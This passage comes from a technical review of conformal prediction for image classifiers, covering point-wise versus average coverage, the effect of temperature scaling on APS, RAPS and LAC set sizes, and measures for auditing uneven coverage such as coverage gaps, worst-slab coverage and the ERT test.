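This simulation also compared worst-slab coverage, with δ = 0.2, against the exact values. Both measures ranked the methods in the same order, which supports using slabs to compare methods on real data. But the test had only two features, and a thousand random directions cover a plane densely. In a space of thousands of features, they are very sparse, and the search could easily miss the worst slab. Simulated data can check other measures in the same way. For example, Braun and colleagues tested theirs on sets with exactly 90% coverage at every input.

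### How coverage changes with the size of the error

Romano and colleagues compared three sources of probabilities, but they could not set the size of the error. It is easy to set in the earlier mixture of 80% easy inputs (0.99, 0.005 and 0.005) and 20% hard ones (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1), by multiplying all the correct logits by a constant. A constant above 1 makes the classifier overconfident, and one below 1 makes it underconfident. The table gives the coverage of APS with a very large calibration set and a target of 90%.

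| Logits multiplied by | Predicted probabilities, hard inputs | Total variation distance, hard inputs | Coverage, easy inputs | Coverage, hard inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47, 0.33, 0.19 | 0.13 | 90% | 89% |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.10 | 91% | 86% |
| 2 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.18 | 92% | 82% |
| 3 | 0.89, 0.11, 0.004 | 0.29 | 93% | 76% |

Average coverage is 90% in every row. As overconfidence grows, coverage falls on the hard inputs and rises on the easy ones, because the hard inputs' true labels get higher scores while the easy inputs' scores hardly change. Underconfidence has almost no effect here, even though the distance is larger than in the third row. It lowers the true labels' scores by similar amounts for both kinds of input. The size of the error alone therefore does not determine how uneven coverage becomes.

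LAC has 99% coverage on easy inputs and 60% on hard ones in all five rows. Multiplying the logits does not change the order in which labels pass its threshold, so its sets stay the same. In this example, LAC's coverage is uneven entirely because of the score, while APS's is uneven entirely because of the probabilities.

If a user knew how large the errors in the estimated probabilities could be, the prediction sets could allow for them. Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, give an example in which label A has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0 and 0.1. The set {A, B} then has at least 90% coverage whatever the exact values are. They also simulated 1,000 inputs with five classes. Each input had ten candidate distributions, and the true distribution was a random weighted average of the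 ten. Sets with at least 90% coverage under all ten candidates also had at least 90% under the true distribution at every input, because coverage under a weighted average of distributions is the weighted average of the coverages. Plug-in sets based on the mean of the ten were smaller but had less than 90% coverage at a substantial share of inputs.

### People's labels in place of the true probabilities

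Simulations cannot show how wrong a neural network's probabilities are on real photographs, because the researcher invents the true probabilities, usually with a simple formula and two to ten features. The researcher may also choose them to expose a problem. Romano and colleagues deliberately picked two settings in which average coverage is a poor guide to point-wise coverage. Their results prove that one threshold can fail badly even with perfect probabilities, but do not measure how often this happens in practice.

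A partial substitute is to ask many people to label the same real input and treat the share who choose each label as its true probability. Javanmardi and colleagues did this with three datasets. CIFAR-10H adds labels from several people to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They also used 3,113 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, where 100 people judged whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. QualityMRI contains 310 magnetic resonance images that several radiologists sorted into two quality classes.

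The researchers averaged the predictions of 12 networks and built randomised APS sets from them in three ways, all with a target of 90%. The plug-in sets used a threshold of 0.9 without calibration. Conformal APS used one label per calibration input, as usual. The third version chose the threshold from the annotators' shares, so that at least 90% of inputs would have at least 90% coverage.

| Dataset | Sets | Inputs with at least 90% coverage | Average coverage | Average size |
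|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Plug-in | 48% | 89% | 0.99 |
| | Conformal | 56% | 90% | 1.01 |
| | Calibrated on shares | 90% | 99% | 1.40 |
| ChaosNLI | Plug-in | 44% | 84% | 1.77 |
| | Conformal | 75% | 91% | 2.06 |
| | Calibrated on shares | 91% | 95% | 2.39 |
| QualityMRI | Plug-in | 17% | 76% | 1.24 |
| | Conformal | 63% | 93% | 1.70 |
| | Calibrated on shares | 94% | 99% | 1.93 |

Conformal calibration brought average coverage to the target on all three datasets, but between a quarter and almost half of the inputs still had less than 90% coverage. The QualityMRI figures are rough because each test set had only about 31 images. The sentence pairs in ChaosNLI are more ambiguous than ordinary text because its creators selected pairs on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

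The share of inputs with coverage below 90% does not measure how far below they are, and on CIFAR-10H many of the shortfalls may be slight. Suppose the network gives all its probability to the right label and the APS threshold is 0.9. The random step then includes that label 90% of the time. If 2% of the annotators chose another label, coverage is 0.9 × 98%, or about 88%, and the image counts as a failure. Across ten random splits of the data, the share of images with at least 90% coverage had a standard deviation of nine percentage points while average coverage hardly changed, as one would expect if many images have coverage close to 90%. Ambiguous images would be a more demanding test. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) keeps only the CIFAR-10H images for which at least two labels have a share of 10% or more, but measures average coverage.

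The third version in the table has a guarantee for most inputs. For each of the n calibration inputs, the method finds the lowest threshold at which coverage, calculated from the annotators' shares, reaches 90%. It then picks a threshold high enough for (n + 1) × 0.9 of these inputs, rounded up. A new input then has at least 90% coverage with probability at least 90%, by the same ranking argument as in split conformal prediction. The impossibility results do not rule out this guarantee, because they assume one label per input. However, the sets are larger. For QualityMRI, they contain 1.93 of the two possible labels on average, so they rarely exclude a label.

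Many labels per input also let researchers measure the total variation distance between a network's probabilities and the annotators' shares. Using another ensemble on CIFAR-10H, Javanmardi and colleagues found a radius that was at least as large as this distance for 90% of images, and returned sets with 90% coverage under every distribution within that radius. The sets averaged 6.55 of the ten labels. When the radius had to be large enough for only 80% of images, the average was 1.72. Sets grow this fast because, once the radius exceeds the permitted error of 0.1, any omitted label could have a probability above that error. If the network puts nearly all its probability on one label, an average size of 6.55 corresponds to a radius of about 0.26, and 1.72 to about 0.11. This suggests that the network's probabilities were within about 0.1 of the annotators' shares for most images but off by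 a quarter or more for one in ten.

To make the errors larger, Javanmardi and colleagues calibrated on clean images and added noise to the test images in increasing amounts. With conformal APS, the share of images with at least 90% coverage was 60% at the lowest noise level, 39% at the middle one and 28% at the highest. Average coverage also fell, from 84% to 51% and then 38%. The noise both makes the predicted probabilities worse and breaks exchangeability, and the experiment does not separate these two effects. In addition, the annotators had labelled the clean images and might have disagreed more about the noisy ones.

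The annotators' shares are only estimates. If a set covers exactly 90% of the labels people would choose, its coverage in a sample of 100 annotators will fall below 90% about 42% of the time. A larger sample would reduce this error, but the shares would still measure opinion. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) describes a guarantee for the labels experts would assign as the best one can hope for, because nobody observes labels from the true distribution. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) discusses the same kind of guarantee for a finite number of annotators, which depends on how their answers are combined. The difference between experts' labels and true labels matters most when the experts make the same mistake. If ten radiologists all overlook the same faint tumour, the label "healthy" has a share of 100%, and a set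 that contains only that label appears to have perfect coverage.

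## Image-classifier experiments with and without conformal calibration

Only a few small datasets have labels from many annotators. In larger benchmarks each picture has one official label, so researchers cannot calculate point-wise coverage. Instead, they measure coverage by class or on average. Two studies that did this for ResNet-152 on ImageNet reached results that seem to conflict. Chzhen and colleagues found that plug-in sets exceeded the permitted error in some classes even after temperature scaling. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that the average coverage of such sets was only half a percentage point below the target.

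### Error rates by class

Chzhen and colleagues took a ResNet-152 already trained on ImageNet and applied the plug-in rule at a range of permitted errors. The labels of the official test set are not public, so they used the 50,000 validation images, 50 from each of the 1,000 classes. For each permitted error, they calculated the share of misses in each class and plotted the median and the 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles across classes.

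With the network's raw probabilities, class error rates exceeded the limit. Temperature scaling, fitted on additional labelled images, removed much of the excess but not all of it. The paper's safety margin, added after temperature scaling, raises the required sum of predicted probabilities by about three percentage points if n is the number of training images. With this margin, the 90th percentile of class error rates stayed within the limit, so about nine in ten classes satisfied it. The plot shows no higher percentiles, so it gives no upper limit on the error in the remaining classes.

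This test is demanding because 50 images give only a rough estimate of a class's error rate. If every class had a true error rate of exactly 10%, 38% of the classes would still have more than five misses among their 50 images by chance, and the 90th percentile would be eight misses, or 16%. Some of the violations in the first two steps may therefore be due to chance. The sets with the margin passed despite this noise, so their average error was probably well below the limit.

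A high error rate in one class also does not prove that the point-wise guarantee failed. ImageNet contains photographs of cars that match both "sports car" and "convertible". If the true probabilities for such a photograph are 0.92 and 0.08, the oracle set at a 90% target contains only "sports car". This meets the target for that input, but the set misses every such photograph labeled "convertible". The error rate for convertibles can then exceed 10% even though no single input's does. But if every image in a class is clear enough to determine its label, the class's error rate is the mean of its images' point-wise error rates, so a class rate above 10% means that some of those images have point-wise error rates above 10%.

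Chzhen and colleagues also tested a method meant to keep the average error at or below 5%. They used half of the labelled validation images to choose one probability cut-off for all images, as LAC does, but without the conformal correction for small samples. They measured the error on the other half. With few examples, the average error fluctuated strongly and tended to be above 5%. The missing correction is a likely reason, since a cut-off that admits the true label for 19 of 20 examples covers only 90.5% of new inputs on average.

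### Smaller sets from a broken promise

At the same permitted error, the smallest sets with a point-wise guarantee cannot be smaller on average than the smallest sets with an average guarantee. Yet on PlantCLEF2015, a benchmark of plant photographs, Chzhen and colleagues found that at some permitted errors the plug-in sets, which target the point-wise guarantee, contained fewer labels on average than the sets with a single cut-off, which target the average guarantee.

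The likely explanation is that the plug-in sets contained the true label less often than claimed. In the earlier example of an overconfident network, the true probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the plug-in set for a 75% target contained one label and covered only 60%. If every input were like this, a single cut-off chosen from labelled data would have to admit the second label to reach 75%. The plug-in method, despite its stricter target of 75% coverage for each input, would return half as many labels because it uses the network's probabilities without checking them against labelled examples, as the conformal method does.

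Chzhen and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that the network may estimate class probabilities poorly on this dataset. They had already applied temperature scaling, so the remaining errors were probably ones that a single temperature cannot correct, such as overconfidence about some species and underconfidence about others.

A fairer comparison is Chzhen and colleagues' plot of average set size against measured average error. On MNIST, the plug-in sets were close to the best possible curve. On PlantCLEF2015, they did no better than lists of fixed length. On ImageNet, the plug-in rule returned more labels for classes with higher error rates, as an adaptive rule should, but its sets were larger on average than fixed-length lists with the same average error.

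### Average coverage and set size on ImageNet

Angelopoulos and colleagues measured this difference for nine pretrained networks on the ImageNet validation images, after temperature scaling. Each of their 100 trials used 20,000 random images for calibration and another 20,000 for evaluation. Their plug-in rule randomly left the last label out of some sets, so that the predicted coverage was exactly 90% instead of at least 90%. Any shortfall in measured coverage is therefore how much the network overestimates its sets' coverage on average.

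The table gives the results for a 90% target. The fixed list is a conformal method that returns the same number of top labels for every image, apart from a random choice between two neighbouring lengths. The LAC figures come from a second run of the experiment.

| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Plug-in coverage | Size: plug-in | Size: APS | Size: RAPS | Size: LAC | Size: fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
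| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 88.9% | 17.1 | 19.7 | 2.00 | 1.65 | 2.42 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 89.5% | 9.78 | 10.4 | 2.11 | 1.76 | 2.63 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 89.6% | 10.3 | 10.7 | 2.25 | 1.87 | 2.83 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 89.4% | 11.2 | 12.1 | 2.29 | 1.90 | 2.84 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 89.6% | 11.8 | 12.3 | 2.57 | 2.05 | 3.14 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 89.5% | 13.4 | 14.1 | 3.54 | 3.00 | 4.75 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 89.5% | 15.5 | 16.2 | 4.43 | 3.64 | 5.72 |
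| Inception | 69.5% | 88.5% | 75.4 | 89.1 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 6.30 |
| ShuffleNet | 69.4% | 89.1% | 28.9 | 31.9 | 5.05 | 4.14 | 6.46 |

At a target of 90%, the plug-in sets covered between 88.5% and 89.6% of images, while every conformal method was within about 0.1 points of the target. At a target of 95%, plug-in coverage was between 93.7% and 94.4%. These gaps are small, but all nine networks fell short at both targets. Even the smallest shortfall, 0.4 points, is about twice the standard error of coverage measured on 20,000 images.

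Some networks need many more extra labels than others to close the coverage gap. For ResNet-152, switching from the plug-in rule to APS raised coverage by half a percentage point and added 0.6 labels per image. For Inception, it raised coverage by 1.5 points and added almost 14 labels per image.

Inception and ResNet-18 have nearly the same accuracy, and both rank the true label among their top five for about 89% of images. Yet the average APS set has 89.1 labels for Inception and 16.2 for ResNet-18. The difference comes from the many labels with tiny predicted probabilities. With RAPS, which penalises low-ranked labels, the averages are 5.32 and 4.43. The two networks are therefore about equally good at placing the true label near the top, and differ mainly in how they distribute the remaining probability.

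In one run with ResNet-152, 14% of the 20,000 images accounted for over four fifths of the average set size. APS returned more than ten labels for each of these images, and more than 100 for 552 of them. It returned at most one label for 58% of the 20,000 images. Sets with up to ten labels contributed less than two labels to the average, which was more than ten.

The true label is seldom that far down the list. ResNet-152 ranked it in the top three for 91% of these images and in the top ten for 96%. APS still returns long lists because, for a confusing photograph, it may have to add hundreds of tiny probabilities to reach the last few percentage points of the required total. These labels are in mostly random order, so many of them have little to do with the picture.

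RAPS avoids most of this, and its sets were smaller than the fixed lists for all nine networks, although Angelopoulos and colleagues had tuned its penalty on separate images to keep the sets small. LAC, which excludes labels with low predicted probability, gave the smallest sets. The plug-in rule and APS returned more labels than the fixed list for every network, which agrees with what Chzhen and colleagues found on ImageNet.

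### A small average shortfall and a wide spread

The two studies are compatible because average coverage can be close to the target even when coverage differs widely between classes. The plug-in sets of Angelopoulos and colleagues covered 89.5% of images with ResNet-152. Chzhen and colleagues did not randomise their plug-in sets, so after temperature scaling their average coverage should have been even higher. If some classes still exceeded the permitted error, the cause must be variation between classes, including chance variation, more than a low average.

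Dabah and Tirer measured this variation for conformal sets with a ResNet-152 on the same validation images. They averaged how far coverage was above or below the 90% target in the 5% of classes with the largest deviations. Without temperature scaling, average coverage over all images was within 0.1 points of the target for every method, but the mean deviation in those 50 classes was 16.0 points for APS, 17.6 for RAPS and 23.1 for LAC. Coverage can exceed 90% by at most ten points, so it was probably too low in most of these classes.

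Part of this spread is noise, because Dabah and Tirer had about 40 images per class left for evaluation. Even if every class had a true coverage of 90%, the 50 largest deviations would average about 11 points. The average for LAC is far higher than that, while the average for APS is only moderately higher. If the true class coverages are roughly normally distributed, their standard deviation is about five points for APS and nine for LAC. With a standard deviation of five points, about one class in six would have coverage below 85%.

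The plug-in sets probably vary about as much as the APS sets, since the two methods differ only in where they stop adding labels. A single conformal threshold can raise average coverage by the missing half point, but it cannot equalize coverage across classes.

### Better calibrated probabilities can give larger sets

Angelopoulos and colleagues applied temperature scaling before conformal prediction. The coverage guarantee holds with or without this step, so it can only affect the size of the sets and how coverage varies. Dabah and Tirer compared conformal sets before and after temperature scaling for six combinations of network and dataset, each with a coverage target of 90%. The class deviation in the table is again the mean over the 5% of classes with the largest deviations.

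| Dataset and network | Fitted temperature | APS size before | APS size after | Class deviation before | Class deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1.23 | 6.34 | 11.1 | 16.0 | 13.8 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 1.02 | 9.6 | 11.3 | 15.7 | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.52 | 5.31 | 9.14 | 12.6 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 1.47 | 4.26 | 6.51 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.76 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
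| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 1.80 | 1.03 | 1.11 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

All six temperatures were above 1, so the networks had been overconfident. Correcting this made APS sets larger in every case, by about 70% for two of the networks, but made coverage more even across classes. RAPS showed the same pattern. On CIFAR-100, chance alone would produce a class deviation of about eight points, so the deviation that remained after scaling may be mostly due to chance. LAC sets hardly changed in size, and their class deviations showed no clear trend.

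The APS sets that Angelopoulos and colleagues reported for ResNet-152 in the earlier table averaged 10.4 labels after temperature scaling. Dabah and Tirer measured a similar average of 11.1 after scaling, but only 6.34 before it. Temperature scaling may therefore have caused much of the size that Angelopoulos and colleagues then removed with a penalty.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, found the same effect with other ways of calibrating probabilities. They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by the network's confidence in its top label and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, six methods reduced this error from 8.8% to between 3.0% and 4.4%. At a 90% coverage target, the average APS set grew from 4.91 labels to 6.69 with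 temperature scaling and to as many as 12.5 with the other methods. On ImageNet, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 3.7% to 2.2% and enlarged the average APS set from 9.06 labels to 12.1.

Two of the six methods change how the network learns. Label smoothing trains it on softened labels, and mixup trains it on blends of images. These two methods produced the largest sets, but their effect on set size may have causes other than better calibration. Temperature scaling gives clearer evidence of calibration's effect because it leaves the order of the labels unchanged.

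### Why a higher temperature enlarges the sets

Dabah and Tirer prove that a temperature above 1 lowers the total probability of the top m labels for every m, unless all labels are equally likely or m is the total number of labels. Without the random term, a label's APS score is the total probability of that label and all labels ranked above it, so all the calibration scores fall, and so does the conformal threshold.

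Flattening the probabilities lowers both the threshold and the running totals for new images, so the size of the sets depends on which falls more. At a target of 90%, the threshold comes from a relatively hard image, for which the network has already spread its probability over several labels. Flattening tends to change that prediction less than the prediction for a typical image, where one label dominates. The typical image then needs more labels to reach the new threshold.

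An exaggerated example with 1,000 classes shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 70% of photographs are clear. For these, the network gives the right label a probability of 0.95 and spreads the other 0.05 evenly over the remaining 999 labels. For the other 30%, five labels are equally likely, and the network gives each of them 0.19 and spreads 0.05 over the rest. We use APS with a large calibration set and a coverage target of 95%, and leave out the random term.

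The threshold is then 0.95, and the sets contain one label for clear photographs and five for hard ones. Suppose we apply a temperature of 1.2. The top probability for a clear photograph falls to 0.79, and the total for the five labels of a hard one falls to 0.83, which becomes the new threshold. Hard photographs still get five labels, but the set for a clear photograph now includes about 195 wrong labels, because the running total has to rise from 0.79 to 0.83 and each wrong label adds only 0.0002.

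Real networks do not spread their remaining probability so evenly, and the effect varies between images. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, Dabah and Tirer found that temperature scaling enlarged the APS sets for about a third of images and left them unchanged for about half. The sets shrank for the small remainder, but by less than they grew for the first third. On CIFAR-10 the effect was slight because the top label alone was right for about 95% of images, which is above the coverage target.

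The usual calibration error concerns only the top label, whereas APS also depends on the probabilities of all the labels below it. One temperature can correct the average confidence in the top label and still leave too much probability on hundreds of labels that are almost never right. Temperature scaling is still worthwhile for plug-in sets, which have no other correction. With APS, the calibration set already corrects average coverage, so temperature scaling mainly makes coverage more even and the sets larger.

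### Temperatures chosen for small sets

Xi and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on ImageNet and found that lower temperatures can give smaller sets. With VGG-16, the average APS set shrank from about 20 labels at a temperature of 1.3 to about five at 0.5.

They then developed a method that chooses the temperature automatically. For each labelled example, it takes the difference between the conformal threshold and the true label's score. A threshold far above that score probably lets in unnecessary labels, while one below it excludes the true label. The method picks the temperature that minimises the average squared difference. It uses examples separate from the calibration set, because choosing the temperature on that set could break exchangeability.

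On ImageNet, the chosen temperatures were between 0.48 and 0.79, so the method made already overconfident networks even more confident. With a 90% coverage target, it reduced the average APS set for ResNet-50 from 9.06 labels to 4.79, and coverage stayed at 90%. The resulting probabilities are useful for building sets, but they are not reliable estimates of the chance that a label is right.

The smaller sets are likely to have less uniform coverage. Dabah and Tirer tested temperatures from 0.3 to 2 and found that, on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, lower ones gave smaller APS and RAPS sets but larger deviations in class coverage. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that their method targets only set size and may not improve coverage for particular inputs. Dabah and Tirer suggest using two temperatures, one to calibrate the probabilities shown to users and another to build the conformal sets. The second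 can be chosen according to whether small sets or uniform coverage matters more in the application.

Xi and colleagues also argue theoretically that lower temperatures give smaller sets, by proving that an upper limit on the expected size of APS sets falls as the temperature falls. However, the size itself does not have to fall with this limit, and at the extremes it sometimes doesn't.

At very low temperatures, the computer rounds the smallest probabilities to zero. Many labels then have a running total of exactly 1, and if the threshold is also 1, the set includes all of them. With a ResNet-18 and temperatures between 0.12 and 0.2, Xi and colleagues found that APS sets became larger again and contained the true label more often than the target rate.

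At very high temperatures, all labels have nearly the same probability, so the APS score depends almost entirely on a label's rank. APS then returns lists of nearly fixed length, which average 2.63 labels for ResNet-152. APS lists averaged 10.4 labels after ordinary temperature scaling, so list size must eventually fall as the temperature rises. In the 2025 version of their paper, Dabah and Tirer describe the overall trend as non-monotonic and give a theory for it.

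All these methods use one temperature for every image. Kazantsev and colleagues instead tune the temperature for each image so that the cumulative probabilities agree with conformal coverage. The conformal step now corrects the probabilities, reversing the usual order. The guarantee is still for average coverage, so the adjusted probabilities can still be wrong for a particular image.

### How far the numbers apply to newer networks

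Most of the networks in these ImageNet experiments are convolutional designs from the 2010s, such as VGG, ResNet and DenseNet. The newest, tested by Xi and colleagues, is ViT-B-16, a vision transformer published in 2021. The tables are therefore a poor guide to how large the prediction sets of a 2026 network would be.

If a classifier's top label is right for more than 90% of images, as on CIFAR-10, that label alone is enough to reach 90% average coverage, and the choice of score or temperature makes little difference to the size of the prediction sets. These choices would matter more at a stricter target, such as 99%, or with more ambiguous images.

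A newer design does not always produce better probabilities for unlikely labels. Of the six networks that Xi and colleagues tested on ImageNet, ViT-B-16 had the largest APS sets before any adjustment, averaging 14.6 labels. At a temperature of 0.52, it had the smallest, averaging 2.3. Temperature does not change the order of the labels, so the network must already have ranked the true label near the top for most images, and its large sets came from the probability it gave to lower-ranked labels.

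## Measuring uneven coverage on real data

An auditor with only one label per input cannot measure coverage at a single input but may still be able to show that coverage varies. If coverage were 90% at every input, nothing about an input would help predict whether its prediction set will miss the true label. So if the auditor finds a pattern in the misses that also holds on fresh examples, that is evidence that coverage is not 90% everywhere.

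### Coverage by set size

One way to look for uneven coverage is to group inputs by the size of their prediction sets. If a rule uses no random numbers, coverage within a size band is the mean of the point-wise coverages of the inputs in that band, so equal point-wise coverage would imply equal coverage in every band.

The table gives Angelopoulos and colleagues' results for ResNet-152 on 20,000 ImageNet images, with a coverage target of 90%. The RAPS penalty starts after the fifth label.

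| Labels in the set | APS: images | APS: coverage | RAPS, λ = 0.01: images | RAPS, λ = 0.01: coverage | RAPS, λ = 1: images | RAPS, λ = 1: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 11,627 | 88% | 11,225 | 89% | 10,027 | 93% |
| 2 to 3 | 3,687 | 91% | 3,741 | 92% | 3,922 | 94% |
| 4 to 6 | 1,239 | 91% | 1,706 | 92% | 6,051 | 83% |
| 7 to 10 | 688 | 93% | 1,314 | 91% | 0 | – |
| 11 to 100 | 2,207 | 94% | 2,014 | 86% | 0 | – |
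| Over 100 | 552 | 97% | 0 | – | 0 | – |

With APS, larger sets have higher coverage. Chance does not explain this, because the 97% coverage on 552 images is more than five standard errors above the target, where one standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. Angelopoulos and colleagues conclude that APS covers hard images too often and easy ones too rarely, because the network's probabilities are far from the true ones.

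The largest sets are better evidence for this than the smallest. The experiment used the randomised version of APS, in which set size also depends on the random number u. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, the network has learned them exactly, and the threshold is 0.9. APS then returns one label a fifth of the time, with 70% coverage, and two labels otherwise, with 95% coverage. Point-wise coverage is exactly 90%, even though the smaller sets have lower coverage. The smallest sets could therefore have 88% coverage even with perfect probabilities. In a set of more than 100 labels, however, the last label has a probability below 1%, so including or omitting it changes coverage by less than one percentage point. With perfect probabilities, these sets would have between 89% and 91% coverage. The observed 97% must come from errors in the probabilities, probably because the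 network gives too much probability to labels far down the list.

A light RAPS penalty removes the largest sets but lowers coverage to 86% for sets of 11 to 100 labels. A heavy penalty shortens the sets for hard images, so the largest remaining sets have 83% coverage.

Angelopoulos and colleagues summarise such tables by the largest deviation from the target in any band. For nine networks, the median over ten trials ranged from 4.7 to 8.8 points with APS and from 2.4 to 5.9 points with RAPS. RAPS had the lower median for every network, after they chose its penalty on separate images to minimise this measure. The measure counts excess coverage the same way as a shortfall. The 7.0 points for ResNet-152 with APS match the excess coverage of its largest sets, which gives users extra labels but causes no additional errors.

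As the earlier example of patients under 25 showed, this check reveals nothing when all sets have the same size.

### Coverage gaps and worst slabs

An auditor can also group inputs by age, by type of camera or by an automatic clustering of their features. The coverage gap is the average difference between each group's measured coverage and the target, ignoring the sign. For G groups with measured coverages Ĉ_1 to Ĉ_G, it is

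(1/G) Σ_g |Ĉ_g − (1 − α)|.

Braun and colleagues describe it as one of the most common measures in the literature. They also define a version that weights each group by its size. If the groups are small and coverage varies smoothly, this version estimates the average deviation of point-wise coverage from the target.

Small groups inflate the measured gap because it uses absolute deviations, so chance deviations in different groups cannot cancel. If coverage is 90% at every input, the true gap is zero, but the expected measured gap is 7.0 percentage points with ten examples per group, 3.3 with 50, and 0.8 with 1,000. If half the groups instead have 95% coverage and half have 85%, the true gap is 5 points. With 50 examples per group, the expected measured gap is then about 5.5 points, only 2.2 more than when coverage is even. Larger groups reduce this noise but can hide real differences within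 each group.

An auditor who does not know which groups matter can search for the one with the lowest coverage, as in worst-slab coverage. Picking the lowest measured value makes the estimate too low on small test sets, even when coverage is the same everywhere.

In simulations with perfectly even coverage, Braun and colleagues confirmed that the shortfall grows with the number of features, since more features allow more distinct slabs. Romano and colleagues removed the bias by measuring coverage in the chosen slab on separate test data. This leaves fewer examples for the search, which may then pick a slab where coverage looks low only by chance and miss one where it really is low.

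### Predicting the misses

Braun and colleagues treat the search for patterns as a classification problem of its own. Their test has four steps:

1. Apply the finished prediction sets to labelled test examples, and mark each example Z = 1 for a hit or Z = 0 for a miss.
2. Divide the examples into, say, five parts. For each part, train a second classifier on the other four to predict the chance h(x) of a hit from the input.
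3. On the part left out, compute the loss of these predictions and the loss of always predicting 1 − α.
4. Subtract the second classifier's loss from the constant's loss, and average over all examples.

The result is called the excess risk of the target coverage, or ERT. A positive value means the second classifier predicts hits and misses better than the constant.

To see what such a gain proves, write c(x) for the point-wise coverage at x and take the squared error as the loss. The expected loss of predicting a value v at x is

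E[(v − Z)² | X = x] = c(x)(1 − c(x)) + (v − c(x))².

The first term is the same for every prediction and drops out of the comparison. The expected gain is therefore

E[(1 − α − c(X))²] − E[(h(X) − c(X))²].

The first part is the mean squared deviation of coverage from the target, which is the quantity the auditor wants. The second part is the second classifier's error, which cannot be negative. The expected gain therefore never exceeds the true deviation, and it can be positive only if coverage differs from the target at some inputs. This argument requires the second classifier to make its predictions on examples it did not train on. Otherwise it could memorise the marks and show a gain even if coverage matched the target at every input.

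In the earlier example, half the inputs had 100% coverage, half had 80%, and the target was 90%. Always predicting 90% gives an expected squared error of 0.09. A second classifier that predicted the true coverages would have an error of 0.08. The gain of 0.01 equals the squared deviation of each half's coverage from the target, 0.1². A classifier that predicted 95% and 85% would gain 0.0075, and one that could not distinguish the two halves would gain nothing. The original classifier gave both halves the same probabilities, but a second classifier can still separate them if it relies on a feature the original did not use.

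Braun and colleagues recommend a version that needs less from the second classifier. Its gain is the average of

sign(h(X) − (1 − α)) × (Z − (1 − α)).

Here the second classifier only has to predict whether coverage is above or below the target. If it is always right, the expected gain is the mean absolute deviation of coverage from the target. In the example, the predictions of 95% and 85% are enough to recover the full 10 points. The auditor can also split this gain into the parts due to excess coverage and to shortfalls.

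A gain shows that coverage misses the target somewhere, but not necessarily that coverage is uneven. If coverage were 93% at every input, a second classifier that always predicted 93% would beat the constant 90%. A gain implies that coverage varies only when average coverage is on target. The inequality also applies to expected values, so a measured gain can be positive by chance. With 1,500 test examples and 90% coverage everywhere, the absolute version has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a gain of one point is weak evidence. If auditors try many second classifiers and report the largest gain, they face the same selection problem as with the worst slab.

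If the second classifier does no better than the constant, coverage may still be uneven, because the second classifier's own error may be as large as the unevenness it is meant to detect. It may be too simple or have too few examples. Suppose the original classifier's sets always miss the true label for a particular tenth of inputs, and no model could learn which inputs these are. No second classifier would then beat the constant, even though coverage for those inputs is zero.

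### How many test examples the measures need

Braun and colleagues compared the measures in a simulation with eight features and a numerical outcome. Only the first feature affects the outcome, which varies several times as much at the ends of that feature's range as in the middle. They tested two kinds of prediction interval with a coverage target of 90%. The first kind, from conformal prediction, has a constant length, so its coverage is too high in the middle and too low at the ends. The second kind uses the true distribution and has exactly 90% coverage at every input. The table gives the results on 1,500 test examples.

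| Measure | Constant-length intervals | Exact intervals |
|---|---|---|
| ERT, absolute version | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| ERT, squared version | 0.009 | 0.000 |
| Coverage gap | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Coverage in the worst cluster | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0% | 79.0% |

The true mean absolute deviation of the constant-length intervals is 9.8 points, so the absolute version recovered nearly all of it. The coverage gap hardly distinguished the two cases. Braun and colleagues describe a rule that sets the number of clusters at about the fourth root of the number of test examples, which gives six clusters of 250 here. With clusters of that size, chance alone produces a gap of about 1.5 points. Each cluster mixes inputs from the middle and the ends, so both reported gaps are what we would expect from chance.

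Worst-slab coverage was far below 90% in both cases, so it indicated a failure where there was none. With 5,000 test examples, worst-slab coverage and the coverage gap each still gave nearly the same result for both kinds of interval. With 50,000, worst-slab coverage still indicated a failure for the exact intervals.

The simulation favours the new test, since decision trees can easily find a single relevant feature among eight. Braun and colleagues therefore also tried several second classifiers on eight real regression datasets. The true deviation is unknown on real data, but the expected gain is a lower bound on it, so a larger gain indicates a better second classifier. They expressed each gain as a percentage of the largest that any classifier achieved on the same dataset at any test size. In the absolute version, a pretrained network for tabular data did best, averaging 73%, while LightGBM,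 which combines many small decision trees, averaged 69%. Averaging the marks within clusters, the idea behind the coverage gap, reached only 34%. In the squared version, these figures were 54%, 46% and 11%. Braun and colleagues suggest LightGBM as the default because it takes only about 2.4 seconds per 1,000 examples on an ordinary processor. For photographs, they recommend a strong image classifier.

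### Results for image classifiers

Braun and colleagues applied the test to conformal sets for four image datasets, including FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They compared LAC with an APS score that fixes u at 1. The KL version of the test uses the logarithmic loss and estimates the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between point-wise coverage and the target.

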